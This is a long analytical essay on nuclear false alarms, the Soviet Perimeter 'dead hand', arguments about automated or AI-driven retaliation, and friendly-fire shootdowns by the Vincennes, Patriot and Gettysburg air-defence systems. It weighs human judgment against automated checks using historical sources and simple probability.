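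The most important dispute is about what Petrov's superiors would have done. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have decided to launch on information from a single source. Russia had an obvious interest in making its command system look safe. But the popular version of the story is true only if every officer and politician above Petrov would have accepted a satellite warning without waiting for the radars, and there is no good evidence that they would have. Petrov clearly did stop a false report from reaching frightened leaders with his endorsement, which was valuable even if somebody above him would have caught the error.

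### The Norwegian rocket

The fifth alarm was unusual because the radar had detected a real rocket. On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the aurora. On a Russian early-warning radar, it resembled a missile fired from an American submarine, possibly one meant to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody passed the notice to the radar crews.

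Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that the launch had led him to activate his portable nuclear command system, a statement IPS also recounts. This is therefore the only one of the five alarms that clearly reached a head of state. There was only one rocket, and within minutes its track showed it heading away from Russia. Relations with the United States were also fairly good, so a surprise attack made little political sense.

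It is hard to tell how close Yeltsin came to a decision. He announced the briefcase's activation himself, early in an unpopular war in Chechnya, when he may have wanted to look in command. The activation could equally mean that the system was working as designed.

### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

Dual phenomenology, the American practice of checking satellite warnings against radar, would have helped in 1960. The moon can cause a false radar warning, but it gives off nothing like the sudden flare of a rocket engine that satellites detect.

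In a real attack, the sensors should also respond in a particular order, which Hart and Goldwater describe as it stood in 1980. Satellites would detect the launch first. A coastal radar would pick up submarine missiles within minutes, and the Arctic radars would pick up land-based missiles several minutes after that. A radar called PARCS would detect the land-based missiles only near the end of their flight. In June 1978, PARCS reported a threat that no earlier sensor had detected. Brzezinski's military assistant, Odom (1978), explained in *Daily Report Item* that this made an attack very unlikely from the beginning. NORAD found a computer error within seven minutes.

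Two sensors cannot independently confirm an attack if their data go through the same computer. In 1979 and 1980 the sensors worked correctly, and the faults were in the equipment that processed or transmitted their data. If SAC had seen only what NORAD sent it, the satellites and the radars would both have appeared to confirm an attack. SAC could spot the error because the satellites and the coastal radar also sent data directly to each of the four main command posts.

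That protection was incomplete because the Arctic radars reported only to NORAD, so the other command posts depended on NORAD's computers for radar confirmation of a land-based attack. After June 1980, NORAD added a screen showing what it was sending out and stopped using attack messages to test its lines. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

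Confirming a warning also takes time, and there may not be enough if a submarine fires from close to the coast. On 3 October 1979 one of three West Coast radars reported with high confidence that a missile would land about 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) recounts that Odom was on the 4 a.m. conference call and told Brzezinski it had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". That autumn he argued against plans to launch American missiles quickly on electronic warning, because he thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" (National Security Archive, 2019).

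### How much one alarm should count

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. The warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives one false alarm every 10,000 days, or about one every 27 years. Over a million days there will be one real attack on average, and about 100 false alarms. So when an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is about 1%:

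0.99 × 0.000001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

Another way to do the calculation is to compare how often the alarm sounds on days with an attack (99%) and on days without one (0.01%). The ratio is 9,900, so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by that amount. One alarm raises the odds from about one in a million to about one in a hundred, and a second raises them to about 98 to one.

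| What the second sensor does | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet (one alarm only) | About 1% |
| Gives an independent alarm of equal quality | About 99% |
| Always repeats the first sensor's alarm, true or false | About 1% |
| Is independent except for a fault that repeats 1 in 100 of the first sensor's false alarms | About 49% |
| Works normally and detects nothing | About 0.01% |

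The third row shows that a second alarm adds nothing if it shares the first one's fault. The fourth row is more worrying because the shared fault is small. The two sensors are independent 99% of the time, but the chance of a real attack is only about 50%, compared with 99% for fully independent sensors. When both sensors are very reliable, nearly all false confirmations come from the faults they share.

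The last row roughly describes the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when the sensors were working and had detected nothing. It applies only if the second sensor would have detected a real attack by then. The Soviet radars would not have done so in the first minutes of Petrov's alarm.

Real warning systems have produced false alarms much more often than the one in the example. Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, or about one every 140 days, and all of them were false alarms or harmless launches. With the same one-in-a-million chance of attack, about one in 7,000 alarms at that level would have been real.

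The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If the daily chance of attack rose to one in a thousand during a severe crisis, a single alarm from the system in the example would be real about 91% of the time. If a working second sensor saw nothing, the chance would still be about 9%. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* lists low tension as one reason the officers in 1979 were sceptical early on.

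### Did people prevent a nuclear war?

In 1979 and 1980, officers stopped the false alarms largely by following their procedures. They called the other command posts, held the conference and checked the direct data. Engineers had installed the separate data lines long before anyone needed them, and without those lines a sensible officer would have had much less reason to doubt the warnings. Orlando concludes from the 1960 alarm and Petrov's that people saved the world by using common sense and departing from their instructions, which may be true of Petrov but isn't true of the officers in 1979 and 1980.

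The October 1979 alarm is a better example of people bending a rule. According to *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have started a wider call that included Brown and Brzezinski. The officers considered this and decided against it. They were right, but if the missile had been real, the delay would have used up several of the few minutes that the country's leaders had.

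The claim that humans saved us implies a comparison with a machine, and whether it holds depends on how the machine is designed. A computer that launched whenever NORAD's message reported more than zero missiles would have started a nuclear war in June 1980. A computer that waited for direct reports from both a satellite and a radar would not have launched in 1979, in 1980 or, most likely, in 1983. These alarms are therefore strong evidence against launching on one unchecked warning, but much weaker evidence that people do better than a well-designed automatic check. People probably add most when something happens that no designer anticipated, as in 1960, when a radar detected the moon and someone thought to ask where Khrushchev was.

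People also caused several of the alarms. Before November 1979, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. Afterwards the government built a separate test centre for $16 million. GAO traced the 1979 and 1980 failures to procedural mistakes and poor software checks on outgoing messages, so the cheap chip was only part of the problem. In 1995 the Norwegians gave proper notice, but Russian officials failed to pass it on.

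We can also only study a history without nuclear war. If an alarm in 1979 had ended in a launch, nobody would now cite it as proof that human judgment works. Every famous false alarm therefore ended safely, whether the people involved were very reliable or just lucky. If people had a 99% chance of stopping each of the five alarms, they would stop all five about 95% of the time; with a 90% chance, they would still do so about 59% of the time. The clean record is consistent with both figures, even though failing one time in ten would be extremely dangerous.

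Despite this selection effect, the record is still some evidence of safety, because a nuclear war in 1979 would probably have left survivors, including some historians. There were also many smaller alarms. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, and none led to an attack. If all 147 had been equally difficult, the failure rate would be below about 2% with 95% confidence. Most were probably easy, however, so they are a poor guide to how a hard case would be handled during a crisis.

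Sagan, a political scientist, made the best-known case against complacency in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). As the National Security Archive summarises it, Scott Sagan treated the alarms as "normal accidents", failures to be expected in any system so complex. He thought officials avoided learning from them by blaming a chip or a wrong tape, and he warned that the same faults could have turned out worse during a Soviet missile test. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, had raised a similar concern in a memorandum of November 1979 (State Department 1979), writing that such alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about handling them disturbed him. Peter Huessy, a defence analyst writing in Warrior Maven, thinks claims of a near miss are greatly exaggerated, and points out that none of these American alarms reached a missile attack conference. That shows only that the people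 below the president caught these particular errors, and Sagan's concern was whether they would catch the next one under worse conditions.

None of the five alarms tested whether people would recognise a real attack. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater praised the controllers for spotting the bad data, but asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a genuine attack if stray data had come first.

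## The Soviet Perimeter system and the case for automated retaliation

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Western writers usually call it the Dead Hand. The better evidence indicates that Perimeter left the last decision to officers in a bunker, though it is unclear how much freedom they had. Popular accounts often describe it instead as a machine that could launch missiles with no human decision.

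### Retaliation after the first explosions

Soviet planners built their command system around retaliating after an attack rather than launching on warning. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, traces this to the late 1960s, when the government considered launch on warning and decided against it. The Soviet Union had no radars abroad, so its leaders would have had very little time to react to a warning. It also needed few surviving weapons to retaliate. One Soviet document that Podvig cites assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

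In peacetime the command system could not physically transmit a launch order. If the early-warning system reported an attack, the General Staff's duty officer would set up a conference call, probably with the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could then send a *preliminary command*, which opened the channels for a launch order but did not order one. They would normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before going further, and even then they could decide not to respond. If Podvig is right, the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov handled in 1983 was more likely to lead to a preliminary command than to a launch.

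The plan still required someone alive to give the order and a working line to the missiles. Perimeter was a backup in case an attack killed those who could give the order or cut the line. The sequence below combines accounts from Podvig, *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) and *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019).

1. The leaders send the preliminary command, which also authorises a reserve command post to order a launch under certain conditions.
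2. Sensors for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The reserve post loses contact with the leaders and with the General Staff's main command post.
4. Authority passes to the officers on duty in a protected bunker, who decide whether to launch.
5. The bunker fires command missiles, which carry powerful radio transmitters and broadcast the launch order in flight to the surviving missiles.

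The broadcast goes straight to the silos, and Ryabikhin writes that the missiles could launch even if their crews were dead. Perimeter automated the launch crews' work, which may explain part of its reputation, even if a person in the bunker gave the order.

### Was Perimeter ever fully automatic?

Much of what outsiders know comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on the system. West Hawaii Today (2012) calls the system he perfected "partially automatic". Bruce Blair and the journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Cold War arms race, also describe human officers in the bunker. Both relied on Yarynich, so their agreement with him is weaker confirmation than it looks.

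Other writers give the machine a larger role. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, describes a computer as central to the system and compares it to the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. Peck goes further in *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, writing that the system would launch missiles without a human pushing a button.

The best evidence against a fully automatic Perimeter comes from Soviet documents. According to Podvig, officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode that they could switch on during a period of threat, while notifying the adversary. The idea didn't get enough support among the leadership, and the system never operated that way. He concludes that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, but adds that outsiders don't know how much autonomy the reserve post's operators had.

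Those documents don't establish how Perimeter works now. In 2011 General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed in a newspaper interview that it still existed and was on duty. Ryabikhin, who served in the Soviet Air Force, writes that Perimeter's capabilities are unknown. He mentions an unconfirmed claim that its central component runs on artificial intelligence software, whereas Schwartz and Horowitz describe the Soviet system as following hard-coded rules. Accounts of when it entered service range from 1984 to 1986.

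### The argument for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, proposed that the United States build such a system, and in a later article they argued that it needs one more than ever. Their main concern is time. The American command system dates from an era when missiles would have come from deep inside Soviet territory. *America Needs a Dead Hand*, Air University's reprint of the first article, lists hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and weaponised AI as reasons the system may now be too slow for a president to make and transmit a considered decision.

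An enemy might hope to escape retaliation by striking Washington first. American submarines would probably survive, but the attack might have killed everyone authorised to give them an order. Lowther and McGiffin propose "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025, *Out of the Loop*). If the system would retaliate whether or not the president survived, an enemy could not escape retaliation by killing the president.

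A dead hand could also make a false alarm less likely to start a nuclear war. A president who fears being killed before giving an order has a reason to launch on sensor data alone. With retaliation assured, the president could wait to see whether any warheads landed. The president would still have some reason to launch early, however, because a dead hand ensures that the order is given but does not protect silo-based missiles, which could be destroyed during the wait.

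Some engineers favour automation because they distrust operators. Ryabikhin reports that Russia's early-warning satellite system was originally going to include a visual channel for operators to evaluate alarms, but it was later dropped. The chief designers argued that highly qualified specialists had written the algorithm and kept testing it, while operators had less training and were subject to their emotions. This argument is reasonable for situations the specialists foresaw, but in 1983 the Soviet satellite system misidentified sunlight on clouds as missiles.

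### Objections to automated retaliation

The safety argument depends heavily on what triggers the launch, and no single trigger provides both a fast response and time to wait. Perimeter would launch only after detecting nuclear explosions, which are much harder to mistake than a radar track, so a system like that could give a president time. A machine that launched on early warning would be fast enough to deal with the threat Lowther and McGiffin describe, but it could also start a war over a false alarm before the president could choose to wait.

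An automatic system that waits for nuclear explosions could still retaliate when no enemy has attacked. If an accident or a terrorist attack set off one nuclear bomb in the capital, the sensors would detect the explosion and the line to the leaders would go dead, so a single event would satisfy two seemingly separate checks. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single explosion, presumably because they would have considered it accidental. An automatic system could hold back in the same way only if its designers had thought of the case and written a rule for it.

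Machine learning would add problems that Perimeter's simpler rules did not have. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that there is little real data on nuclear war to train a model on, and that it is hard to tell how such models reach their decisions. Any automated system could also be hacked. They cite war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which some teams could hack their opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the teams with this ability launched a nuclear attack. An enemy that thought it could disable a dead hand might therefore be more willing to strike.

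The leaders would also have to judge when to activate the system, and bad software could mislead them. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression, and the resulting bias contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, accepts that America's adversaries are modernising their arsenals but thinks that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". Such a system would cover only the narrow case in which enough weapons survive an attack but nobody with the authority to use them does. Presidents have covered that case by delegating authority to commanders. Delegation carries a risk of unauthorised launch, but a commander can notice that an explosion looks like an accident, or that the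 fighting has stopped.

Very few scholars want to automate the launch decision, and even those relatively optimistic about nuclear AI generally want a person to make it. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Chris McGuire says he expects leaders to delegate many decisions to AI, perhaps including some launches, once nuclear weapons are flying. His position leaves some room for a dead hand such as Perimeter, which would act only after that point.

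Secrecy is a further difficulty, because a dead hand can deter only an enemy who knows about it. Podvig writes that the Soviet Union did not try to explain the basic principles of its command procedures to the United States. Perimeter can hardly have deterred Americans who had never heard of it, although it may have reassured Soviet leaders that they could safely wait.

### Automated threats in a survey experiment

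Lowther and McGiffin want automation to deter an attack on the United States. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, worry that an aggressor could use it to stop others from helping its victim. A threat to launch nuclear weapons at a nuclear-armed state is normally hard to make credible, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. They compare such a standoff to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer might gain the same advantage, since the computer would launch even if launching were suicidal.

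They tested this idea on two samples of the British public and one of members of parliament. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin keeps control of the launch, while in the other Russian AI systems will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

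In the first two studies, each person read one version. The first study also included an explicit statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement from the later studies to make the test harder. Because they had only 117 MPs, they showed each MP both versions in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060 people) | MPs, October 2024 (117 people) |
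|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | 0.56 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Willingness to defy it | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 percentage points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 percentage points higher | Higher | 1.61 points higher, not statistically significant |

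These differences are in percentage points, which can give a different impression from relative changes. In the first study, 20% of people strongly opposed defying an automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the threat that Putin controlled. Strong opposition was therefore 9.1 percentage points higher for the automated threat, or nearly double.

The MPs' results are harder to interpret because automation made them less willing to defy Putin but hardly changed how likely they thought he was to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The 9-point drop in willingness amounts to about ten MPs and was the only clear effect among the three measures. The *Autopilot* article summarises the experiment as showing that automated threats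 were more credible, which is true of the public samples but not of the MPs.

The MPs' estimates also depended more on whether the threat was explicit than on whether it was automated. The 2025 version of the paper includes a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention using nuclear weapons. After reading it, MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% on average, compared with 38.5% after the explicit threat and 39.1% after the automated one.

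The experiment probably tests automation under more favourable conditions than a real crisis would offer, because respondents were told as fact that the system was on. A real government couldn't easily inspect Russia's launch software, so it would have to wonder whether Putin was bluffing or had kept a secret way to switch the system off. The system in the scenario also differs greatly from Perimeter, because a conventional military operation triggers it and it is meant to protect an invasion. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a dead hand would deter a nuclear attack.

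### What the officers in the bunker could judge

If Perimeter ever reached its fourth step, the officers on duty would know that the leaders had sent the preliminary command, that nuclear weapons had exploded and that they had lost contact with Moscow. They might not know who had attacked, or whether the leaders had decided against retaliation before communications failed. According to Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, the decision would fall to someone many ranks below a senior commander like Petrov. Unlike Petrov, who could telephone his superiors, the bunker officers would have authority only because they could not reach anyone above them.

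The officers could still refuse to launch, which would be valuable if the explosion had been an accident. But the system was built to make retaliation certain, and the more likely the officers were to refuse, the less certain retaliation would be. The system's designers would therefore have had good reason to choose officers who would launch once the conditions were met.

Delegating in advance also splits the decision into steps that are each easier to take. Podvig notes that leaders would not find the preliminary command prohibitively hard to send, because it doesn't launch anything. The officers who later found the conditions met could reasonably feel that the leaders had already made the decision. A retaliation might therefore go ahead with human approval at each step but without anyone having judged whether it was right in that particular case.

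## Air-defence errors when crews had seconds to decide

Unlike a president facing a nuclear alarm, a crew defending a ship or a city against missiles usually can't decide to wait, because waiting means being hit. But a crew that fires at the wrong target may kill the people in a friendly or civilian aircraft. American crews have made that error several times. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003 Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea.

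| | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system showed | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | Two friendly aircraft, labelled as missiles | Friendly jets tagged "unknown" |
| Operating mode | A person had to fire | Largely automatic | A person decided to fire |
| What the crew believed | An Iranian fighter was diving at the ship | Probably that the labels were right | Cruise missiles were approaching |
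| Who could authorise firing | The captain, with his superior's agreement | Not in the public summary | The captain, though the carrier's staff could stop him |
| Time to decide | About four minutes' notice, under a minute at the end | Not in the public summary | Not published; the two shots came within about a minute |
| Official finding | The captain acted properly on wrong information | Operators needed more control | The captain's decision was neither reasonable nor prudent |

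### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's Aegis system combined a powerful radar with computers that tracked many targets at once. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony for the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

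The tapes showed an ordinary airliner climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and sending a code that airliners use. The code was part of *identification friend or foe* (IFF), in which an aircraft's transponder replies to a radio signal sent to identify the aircraft.

The crew came to believe that the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter. An operator briefly picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. His equipment was still set to the distance of the airport and did not follow the airliner automatically, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and the others began to treat that as fact. It was easy to believe because Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas and intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend.

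| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | The radar detects the aircraft at 900 feet |
| 06:49–06:50 | About 40 | The ship starts sending radio warnings; the operator reports an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 28 | The captain's superior agrees that he may fire at 20 miles, after a warning |
| 06:52 | 20 | The captain holds fire; the aircraft climbs through 10,000 feet |
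| After 06:53:45 | 15 to 12 | A crew member reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 9 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, killing all 290 people on board |

Captain Will Rogers held fire when the supposed fighter was 20 miles away because his ship had detected no radar signals from it. He was also directing the fight with the gunboats, one of his guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had made the ship lean heavily. He relied on an adviser sitting next to him for the air picture.

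A petty officer repeatedly told the adviser and the captain that the aircraft was losing height and gaining speed, and by the end he was shouting. The adviser passed this on as fact without checking the readout on his console, which showed the aircraft climbing. The large shared screens could not show altitude as it changed. General George Crist, who reviewed Fogarty's report as head of US Central Command, noted that a quick look at the readout would have exposed the mistake. The adviser could have made that check even in the last minute. Crist favoured the explanation that the petty officer was already certain of an attack and rejected any information that didn't fit, which the report calls "scenario fulfillment".

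Involving more people provided little protection because they lacked independent evidence. Rogers's superior agreed to the attack after the Vincennes crew told him that an Iranian F-14 was approaching. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether they had concluded this independently. USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had data that matched a normal airliner. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, a less reliable source than the official report, adds that the Sides crew judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before Vincennes fired. If so, a crew that wasn't fighting gunboats interpreted much the same data correctly.

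Crist and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, both concluded that Rogers had acted properly given what he had been told. Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been "pivotal". Crowe doubted it, arguing that Rogers would have had to treat any unidentified aircraft in that position as a threat. If Crowe was right, the rule for labelling aircraft mattered more than the misread altitude. Task-force guidance classed every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner was presumed hostile until there was evidence that it was harmless. Crist ordered that guidance corrected.

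Crowe put most of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. He also recommended that Aegis show on its large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Only one officer was reported to have been censured, and the defence secretary's covering memorandum to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) directed that the censure be withdrawn.

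Crowe had initially passed the crew's errors on to the public, announcing that the aircraft was diving, outside its normal corridor and flying at over 500 mph. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty contradicted him on all three points.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against *anti-radiation missiles*, which home in on a radar's signal, but it had no assigned role against aircraft. Fox News reported that Patriot batteries nevertheless shot down one British and one American fighter, killing three aircrew. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names one of them as Lieutenant Nathan White.

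In both cases, the first error was Patriot's misclassification of the aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system had classified one as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The public summary of the board's classified report does not specify which was which.

On Vincennes, anyone who looked at the right readout would have seen that the report of a diving fighter was wrong. Patriot's operators had less information to check the system's labels against. The military IFF system performed very poorly, and a battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone", with weak links even to its own headquarters. The Board also found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software. SpaceNews concluded from this that the Pentagon had given Patriot too much autonomy,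 but the Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. It is therefore uncertain whether more sceptical operators would have saved the aircraft.

The Board's main complaint was that Patriot's design did not suit this war. Automatic operation makes sense during a heavy missile attack, when most of what approaches is hostile. In Iraq, Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. It shot down two friendly aircraft, which was only about one for every 20,000 flights but nearly one in five of its 11 targets.

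The same numbers make a missing IFF reply very weak evidence of an enemy. If IFF failed on, say, 1% of friendly flights, 410 friendly flights would give no reply, or about 45 for every enemy missile. Operators need other evidence before they treat a missing reply as hostile, such as a flight path that no aircraft could follow.

The IFF system had already performed badly in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It recommended repairing IFF, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. Better training alone would not give an isolated crew a second source of information.

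Human identification also failed in Iraq when, in a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

### USS Gettysburg

Gettysburg was responsible for air defence in the carrier USS Harry S. Truman's strike group, which was fighting Houthi forces in Yemen. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Gettysburg then fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier and hit one. Its two crew members ejected and survived, and the second missile passed just behind the other jet.

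The crew of USS Gettysburg didn't know how poor its information was. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had gone down for about three hours that evening. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing intermittently, but the people on watch didn't know it wasn't working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land. Air Force Times (2025) reports that the crew thought all friendly aircraft were back on the carrier and tagged the two jets "unknown". The crew then identified the jets as cruise missiles.

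The captain decided to fire, so a human was in the loop. The strike group's battle watch captain was on the loop because he could have told Gettysburg to stop. He gave no such order for almost five minutes after the first report of firing, even though someone had radioed, "Stop shooting at us." Both missiles left the ship within about a minute, so he would have had to act almost at once to prevent the second shot. Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

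Aegis apparently had an automatic safeguard as well. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the system sends an encrypted IFF challenge before any shot and blocks the missile if it gets a friendly reply. This fails if the reply doesn't get through. Eyer, writing before the Navy published its findings, says software faults were delaying some IFF messages. In his account, one operator had earlier received a friendly reply from the jet. Another had recognised its radar, but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer.

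The official inquiry also found both human and technical failures. Investigators faulted crew members at every level for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites this lack of joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that the crew did not challenge the captain firmly enough. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the combined risk of poor equipment and limited proficiency. The IFF problem also affected other ships, and the Navy has spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

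Investigators nevertheless called the Gettysburg captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They judged it against all the information available to him, whereas Crist and Crowe had judged Rogers mainly by what his subordinates told him. Rogers might well have failed the stricter test, because his own ship's data showed the aircraft climbing. That test gives captains a reason to find out whether their equipment works and whether their crews will speak up, but it is less fair when nobody told them about the faults.

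### Why missile defence leaves so little room for approval

The time a crew has to decide depends on the weapon's speed and how far away the radar first detects it. Suppose a ship's radar detects a cruise missile 30 kilometres away, flying low at 300 metres a second. It will arrive in 100 seconds. To destroy it at least 9 kilometres away, the crew must hit it within 70 seconds of detection. An interceptor averaging 900 metres a second takes 10 seconds to fly 9 kilometres, so the crew must launch it within 60 seconds of detection. If the software takes 15 seconds to establish a track, the crew has 45 seconds to decide.

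About 45 seconds might be enough for an officer to check one target's altitude, IFF reply and radio calls. If four missiles arrive together and one officer approves each shot in turn, the officer has about 11 seconds for each. With eight missiles it is under six seconds, without allowing time for a second shot if the first misses. The officer could still approve every shot, but would have almost no time to check whether each target was really a missile.

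Attack drones are often much slower. One flying at 50 metres a second and detected at the same distance would take ten minutes to arrive. A person could comfortably assess one drone in that time, but an attacker can send many, perhaps mixed with missiles, which can leave the crew with too many decisions to make.

Holding fire by default also risks lives. Suppose an incoming object is either a missile that will kill 30 sailors unless the crew shoots it down, or a friendly jet with two people on board. If every life counts equally and the crew's shot would hit in either case, firing saves lives on average when the chance of a missile is above about 6%. If the jet is replaced by an airliner with 290 people on board, the chance has to be above about 91%.

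A label such as "unknown assumed enemy" leaves out what the captain most needs to know, which is what else the target could be. Crowe argued that Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft the same way as an F-14. That is hard to accept if an airliner was one of the likely alternatives, although a captain also has a particular duty to his own crew.

### The case for supervised automatic fire

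In a supervised automatic mode, the system attacks anything that meets preset criteria, with a human on the loop. The main argument for this mode is that it can save people under attack when approving each strike would take too long. Crowe defended sending an Aegis cruiser to the Gulf partly because of Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles, which could reach their targets in seconds. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, makes special allowance for supervised defences of this kind.

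Patriot's record in 2003 supports the argument for automation. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Critics of automation should count the people this protected as well as the three aircrew killed by Patriot missiles. However, the ballistic missiles were relatively slow and didn't break up in flight, and the record doesn't show how many a crew would have stopped if it had had to approve each shot.

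People who accept Iron Dome usually do so because its targets are munitions. That reasoning depends on correct classification, and Patriot's software labelled two crewed aircraft as munitions.

Supervision can also become a formality if the operator has only seconds to cancel a shot and only the system's own label to judge by. The shootings can't be used to estimate how often operators follow a wrong label, because there is no inquiry when an operator correctly overrules one. Controlled experiments on automation bias can measure this better.

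A person can contribute more by deciding in advance when the system may fire by itself. A crew could let it fire automatically at objects moving like ballistic missiles during a heavy attack, but require approval when friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby. These rules need to change as air traffic changes. Patriot, for example, was set up for heavy missile attacks but then operated beneath thousands of friendly flights.

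Whether automatic fire would have spared Flight 655 depends on the firing rule. A rule to shoot at any unidentified aircraft that came within ten miles and ignored warnings would have destroyed it too. A rule that also required direct radar measurements to show the aircraft descending would have spared it, but might also have let through a real fighter that attacked in level flight.

### The counter-drone memorandum of September 2026

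On 28 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memorandum to get counter-drone systems to military units faster. In it he tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such systems, but according to ExecutiveGov the memorandum does not change the existing rules on using them.
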